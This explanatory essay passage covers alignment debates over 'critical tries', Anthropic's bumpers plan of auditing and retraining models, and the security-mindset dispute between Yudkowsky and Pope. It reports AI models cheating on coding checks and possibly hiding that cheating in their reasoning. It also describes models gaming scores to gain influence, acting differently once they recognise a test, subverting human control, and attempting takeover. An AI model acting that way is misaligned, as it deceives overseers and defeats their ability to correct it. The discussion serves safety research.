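Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, expects several critical tries. In a comment on the 2026 post, he writes that each level of AI capability brings some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe. He thinks people can substantially reduce that probability beforehand by doing research on weaker systems, getting as much useful work out of them as possible, and strengthening the world's defences. The benefit depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. The tries end either in catastrophe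 or when people can hand over to AI systems that will manage safely from then on.

For example, if there are five such levels and each carries an independent 10 percent risk, the chance of getting through all of them is 59 percent. If preparation halves the risk at each level, the chance rises to 77 percent. Marks complains that Yudkowsky often describes how such preparation can fail but rarely engages with the best reasons for expecting it to work.

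Kokotajlo also expects several critical tries but is much more pessimistic. If there were only one try, and the people involved were no more over-optimistic than usual, he would put the chance of success at about two-thirds. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of at least one failure is 56 percent. After also accounting for secrecy, poor understanding of how AI works and, above all, competition between companies, he puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 percent if the companies keep racing. He admits he has no good way to calculate this, so the figures are best read as his opinion.

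His more useful suggestion is to treat both "first" and "critical" as matters of degree. Launching astronauts in a capsule identical to ten that have already flown safely is hardly a first try. An AI developer can make a try less like a first one by running very realistic tests that the model can't recognise as tests. Monitoring, backup safeguards, and rewards that give the AI a reason to cooperate can make the try less critical. In the invented example, realistic tests would reveal hidden failure modes, and the other measures would make failure survivable.

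### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) is a plan for early AI systems about as capable as human experts. Its authors do not expect anyone to understand alignment well enough in time to get it right at the first attempt. They propose to rely on catching mistakes, as the bumpers in a children's bowling lane keep a badly aimed ball out of the gutter:

1. The developer trains a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, using existing methods.
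2. During training, it audits the model in many different ways, such as by examining its internal workings and red-teaming its behaviour.
3. If there is a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, for instance in the training data or in the way it scored the model's work.
4. It returns to a point in training before the problem arose, changes whatever seems to have caused it, and trains the model again.
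5. It repeats this until the warnings stop, or changes its plans if the same failure keeps coming back.
6. It releases the model in stages, keeps monitoring it, and goes back to the third step if a serious warning appears.

The plan assumes that the warnings will stop after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model which no longer triggers any is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic says it is not certain of either. It gives an example of the loop from its own work, in which partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks by satisfying the automatic checks without solving the problem, and changes to the training partially fixed this.

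No single bumper is reliable enough, but Anthropic expects that half a dozen, each built to a high standard, would catch any dangerous misalignment in an early system. To test this, it wants researchers who know all the bumpers to try to build a deliberately misaligned model that gets past them. If such a model gets through, the bumpers need more work. Catching every attempt would still be only weak evidence of safety, because a model could be misaligned in many other ways.

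The main danger is that repeated repairs might remove the warnings without removing the fault. Suppose half of all retrained models are sound, and the bumpers flag 99 percent of the unsound models and none of the sound ones. If the developer retrains until a model passes, this takes about two attempts on average, and only about 1 percent of the models that pass are unsound.

Now suppose alignment is much harder, and only one retrained model in 100 is sound. The developer needs about 50 attempts on average to get a model that passes, and about half of the models that pass are unsound, even though the bumpers are as good as before. A model that passes after 50 attempts therefore deserves much less trust than one that passes on the first attempt.

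The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent of the last. In practice, the developer bases each repair on the warnings, and this could make matters worse. For example, if the developer penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating, the model might learn to cheat without mentioning it.

Anthropic acknowledges this problem. It thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the bumpers might run the loop thousands of times without undermining them, but that with only two or three, even a handful of rounds could be too many. A developer could also hold some tests back and never use their results to guide training. It could use each one for only a single final check, because fixing a failure the test found would bring that test into the loop.

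Anthropic also expects both hypotheses behind the plan to start failing for systems that reason much better than people. It hopes that by then earlier systems will be doing much of the safety research, which is also one of Christiano's reasons for optimism. But handing that research to AI systems might itself be the first critical try. Greenblatt lists this handoff as one candidate, along with the first moment when AI systems could take over if they all conspired, and the superintelligence that AI systems might later build.

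A warning helps only if the developer acts on it. Kokotajlo has run war games in which AI systems told the heads of their companies that they could not reliably align the next model and needed more time. The players running the companies overruled them because rivals were close behind. These games are weak evidence of what real executives would do, and OpenAI did pause a long-horizon model in 2026. Still, Anthropic says that if alignment proves slow and expensive, its plan depends on competition and regulation leaving developers enough time.

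### Is a model in training an enemy?

Much of the language in the argument about critical tries comes from computer security, and some researchers think the comparison is misleading. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* is part of an exchange between Yudkowsky and another AI researcher, Quintin Pope. Yudkowsky recommends a *security mindset*, the habit of looking for ways a system could be made to fail, and thinks ordinary paranoia is not enough.

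Pope objects that security experts face people who study their systems and look for a way in, while the training process involves no such adversary. A developer that created a misaligned AI would have an adversary and should think like a security expert. But the research problem is how to avoid creating one, and Pope thinks developers have made great progress on that through ordinary experiments.

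Neural networks are less brittle than conventional programs. Removing a few of a network's internal numbers at random usually does little harm, while one wrong character can stop a program from running. But random damage is a much easier test than a deliberate attack. KataGo played Go far better than any human and still lost to opponents trained to find its blind spot. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, who helped break many defences against such attacks, presents the field's history to alignment researchers as a warning.

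Yudkowsky also agrees with Pope that developers should prevent an AI adversary from arising, though they disagree about how likely one is to arise by accident. According to *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Yudkowsky thinks developers should never build a powerful adversary and then hope to defeat it, and he treats an AI's niceness as the first line of defence.

*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* also describes how that could happen. Training favours models that score well. A model whose goal is to gain influence has a reason to score well, because developers are more likely to trust and use models that do. Its scores alone would not distinguish it from a model with the intended goals. The paper leaves open how often training would produce such a model.

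By 2025 there was some evidence on both sides. Anthropic cites several experiments in which some uses of standard training methods produced models that tried to subvert human control. It also reports essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. That is encouraging, but researchers are more likely to learn of cases that testing can catch.

The argument about first critical tries does not require an enemy, so it holds even though Pope is right that a model in training is not one by default. Mars Observer failed without an adversary, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did real damage although nobody had set out to make them the company's enemy. An adversary can also hide a fault until the tests are over, which in the invented example could turn visible failure modes into hidden ones.

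Security researchers usually want to see an attack demonstrated before they take it seriously. That standard is sensible for an email agent, whose makers can watch it fail and then repair it, but nobody can apply it to a failure that leaves no survivors. People can still ask for demonstrations of the separate parts on weaker systems, such as a model recognising a test, behaving differently because of it, and acting against its makers when it predicts that it can succeed. Greenblatt and Yudkowsky disagree about how far such results carry over to a stronger system.

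The comparison with security also gives defenders some hope, because an AI that wanted to take over would face a first try of its own, as several commenters on Yudkowsky's post discussed. It could not rehearse against the real world, and a failed attempt might alert people. One commenter guesses that such an AI would have between 10 and 1,000 tries, few enough for defenders to have a chance. Another fears that a series of clumsy failures would convince people that the danger was small, while later models learned from those failures.
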